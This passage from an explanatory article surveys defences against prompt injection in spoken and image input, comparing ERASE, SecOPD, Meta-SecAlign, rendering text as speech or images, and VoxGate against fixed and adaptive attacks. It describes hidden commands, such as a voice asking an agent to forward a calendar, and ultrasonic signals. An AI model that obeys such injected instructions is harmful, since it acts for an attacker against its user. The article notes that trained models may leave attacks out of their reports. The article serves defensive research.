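ERASE and SecOPD performed about equally well on sound. Each was ahead on one of the two models, but gaps of one or two points on 1,000 questions are too small to show which is better. More importantly, both compare the model with its own behaviour when there is no attack, which protects the answer the user asked for as well as blocking the one the attacker wanted.

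### Do models give speech less authority than text?

*Render Before Reading* proposes a defence that needs no training. A program converts untrusted text into an image or synthetic speech before the model receives it, while the user's request stays as text. In tests, converting the text to speech cut the success rate of attacks to 1.3% with GPT-Audio-Mini and 15.8% with Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, less than a third of the rate for text in both cases.

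The proposed explanation is that models learn to follow instructions mainly from written examples and encounter speech largely as something to transcribe. The best evidence for this comes from tests with images. The base version of Qwen3.5-9B followed 2.4% of attacks in text and none in images. After instruction training, the model followed 69.0% in text but only 4.8% in images. Training three models on harmless instructions written in images raised the success rate of attacks through images by 13 to 19 percentage points, even though the training included no attacks.

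The team didn't repeat that last experiment with sound, but the result is worrying for voice agents. Developers have to teach a voice agent to obey speech, because its users speak to it. If sound behaves like images, an agent that gets better at following spoken requests will get less protection from receiving untrusted material as speech. An agent in a kitchen also can't use the difference between text and speech to tell a user's request from the television, because both arrive as sound.

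A developer might still use the effect for recordings by transcribing the user's own request and leaving the recording as audio, though this is untested. It would be a poor idea for room sound, because a recogniser could transcribe the television along with the user, and the model would then give both the weight it gives text.

The speech tests used only fixed attacks. In the image tests, the researchers also used attackers who adapted, including seven human experts. The success rate against Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 97.6% for attacks in text to 9.5% for attacks in images, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite still followed 97.8% of attacks in images. The speech version might therefore resist adaptive attacks or fail against them. The researchers call it a proof of concept and don't recommend deploying it.

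### Where trained resistance stops

Most of the attacks in the main ERASE test used a fixed wording to ask the model to print a string of letters. These attacks are easy to score but very similar, so Hong and colleagues also tried 75 other instructions, such as replying in Portuguese or encoding the answer. Without a defence, the smaller model followed 41.9% of these and the larger one 59.2%. After ERASE training, each followed 0.2%. This suggests that the models learned more than to reject one phrase. However, the 1,000 questions used only 167 different recordings, and none of the attacks involved a tool.

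The attackers also never adapted their method to the defence. In text, adapting the attack makes a large difference. Peng and colleagues trained a separate language model to find attacks against each defended version of Qwen3.6-27B, and gave it ten attempts at each task.

| Defence, text only | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 97.9% |
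| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 94.0% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 9.0% |

Meta-SecAlign let through almost nothing in the fixed audio test but failed here, so a score of zero in that test is little evidence that a model can resist a determined attacker. SecOPD's 9.0% is encouraging for ERASE, which trains models in a similar way, but Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested ERASE against adaptive attacks.

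ERASE and SecOPD also assume that trusted input is already separated from untrusted input, but a voice agent has to make that distinction itself. In the ERASE tests, the trusted question arrived as text and only the recording could contain an attack. Peng and colleagues state that their method can't protect an agent that must infer from context which parts of its input to trust. VoxGate addresses that problem, but its training included bystanders and no attackers. Nobody has yet combined the two approaches and tested the result on a user and an attacker speaking into the same microphone.

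The injected voice in ERASE also had a stretch of the recording to itself. If an attacker speaks over a meeting, silencing that stretch would also remove what the participants said during it. A researcher who mixed the voices could use the original meeting recording as the reference, but Hong and colleagues did not try this.

None of these training studies covers commands hidden in music, ultrasonic commands or imperceptible perturbations. Chen and colleagues didn't retrain any of the models that AudioHijack attacked, and wrote in April 2026 that no dedicated defence against their kind of attack existed. Somebody may have trained a model against such signals since then. The results for audible speech don't show whether that training would work. Ultrasonic commands might be the easiest to train against, because the microphone turns them into a second voice that a model like VoxGate could learn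 to ignore. A perturbation may contain no voice at all, and an attacker with access to the retrained model could compute a new one.

Training a model to ignore instructions may also make it less informative. Peng and colleagues note that SecOPD teaches the model to reason as though the injection weren't there, so its reasoning doesn't mention the attack. ERASE has a similar training target, since the frozen copy receives silence in place of the command. A model trained this way might summarise a voice message correctly but not tell the user that it also contained a request to forward their calendar. It could also leave a genuine request out of meeting minutes. Hong and colleagues checked that their models still transcribed ordinary speech, but they didn't ask the models what the injected voice had said.
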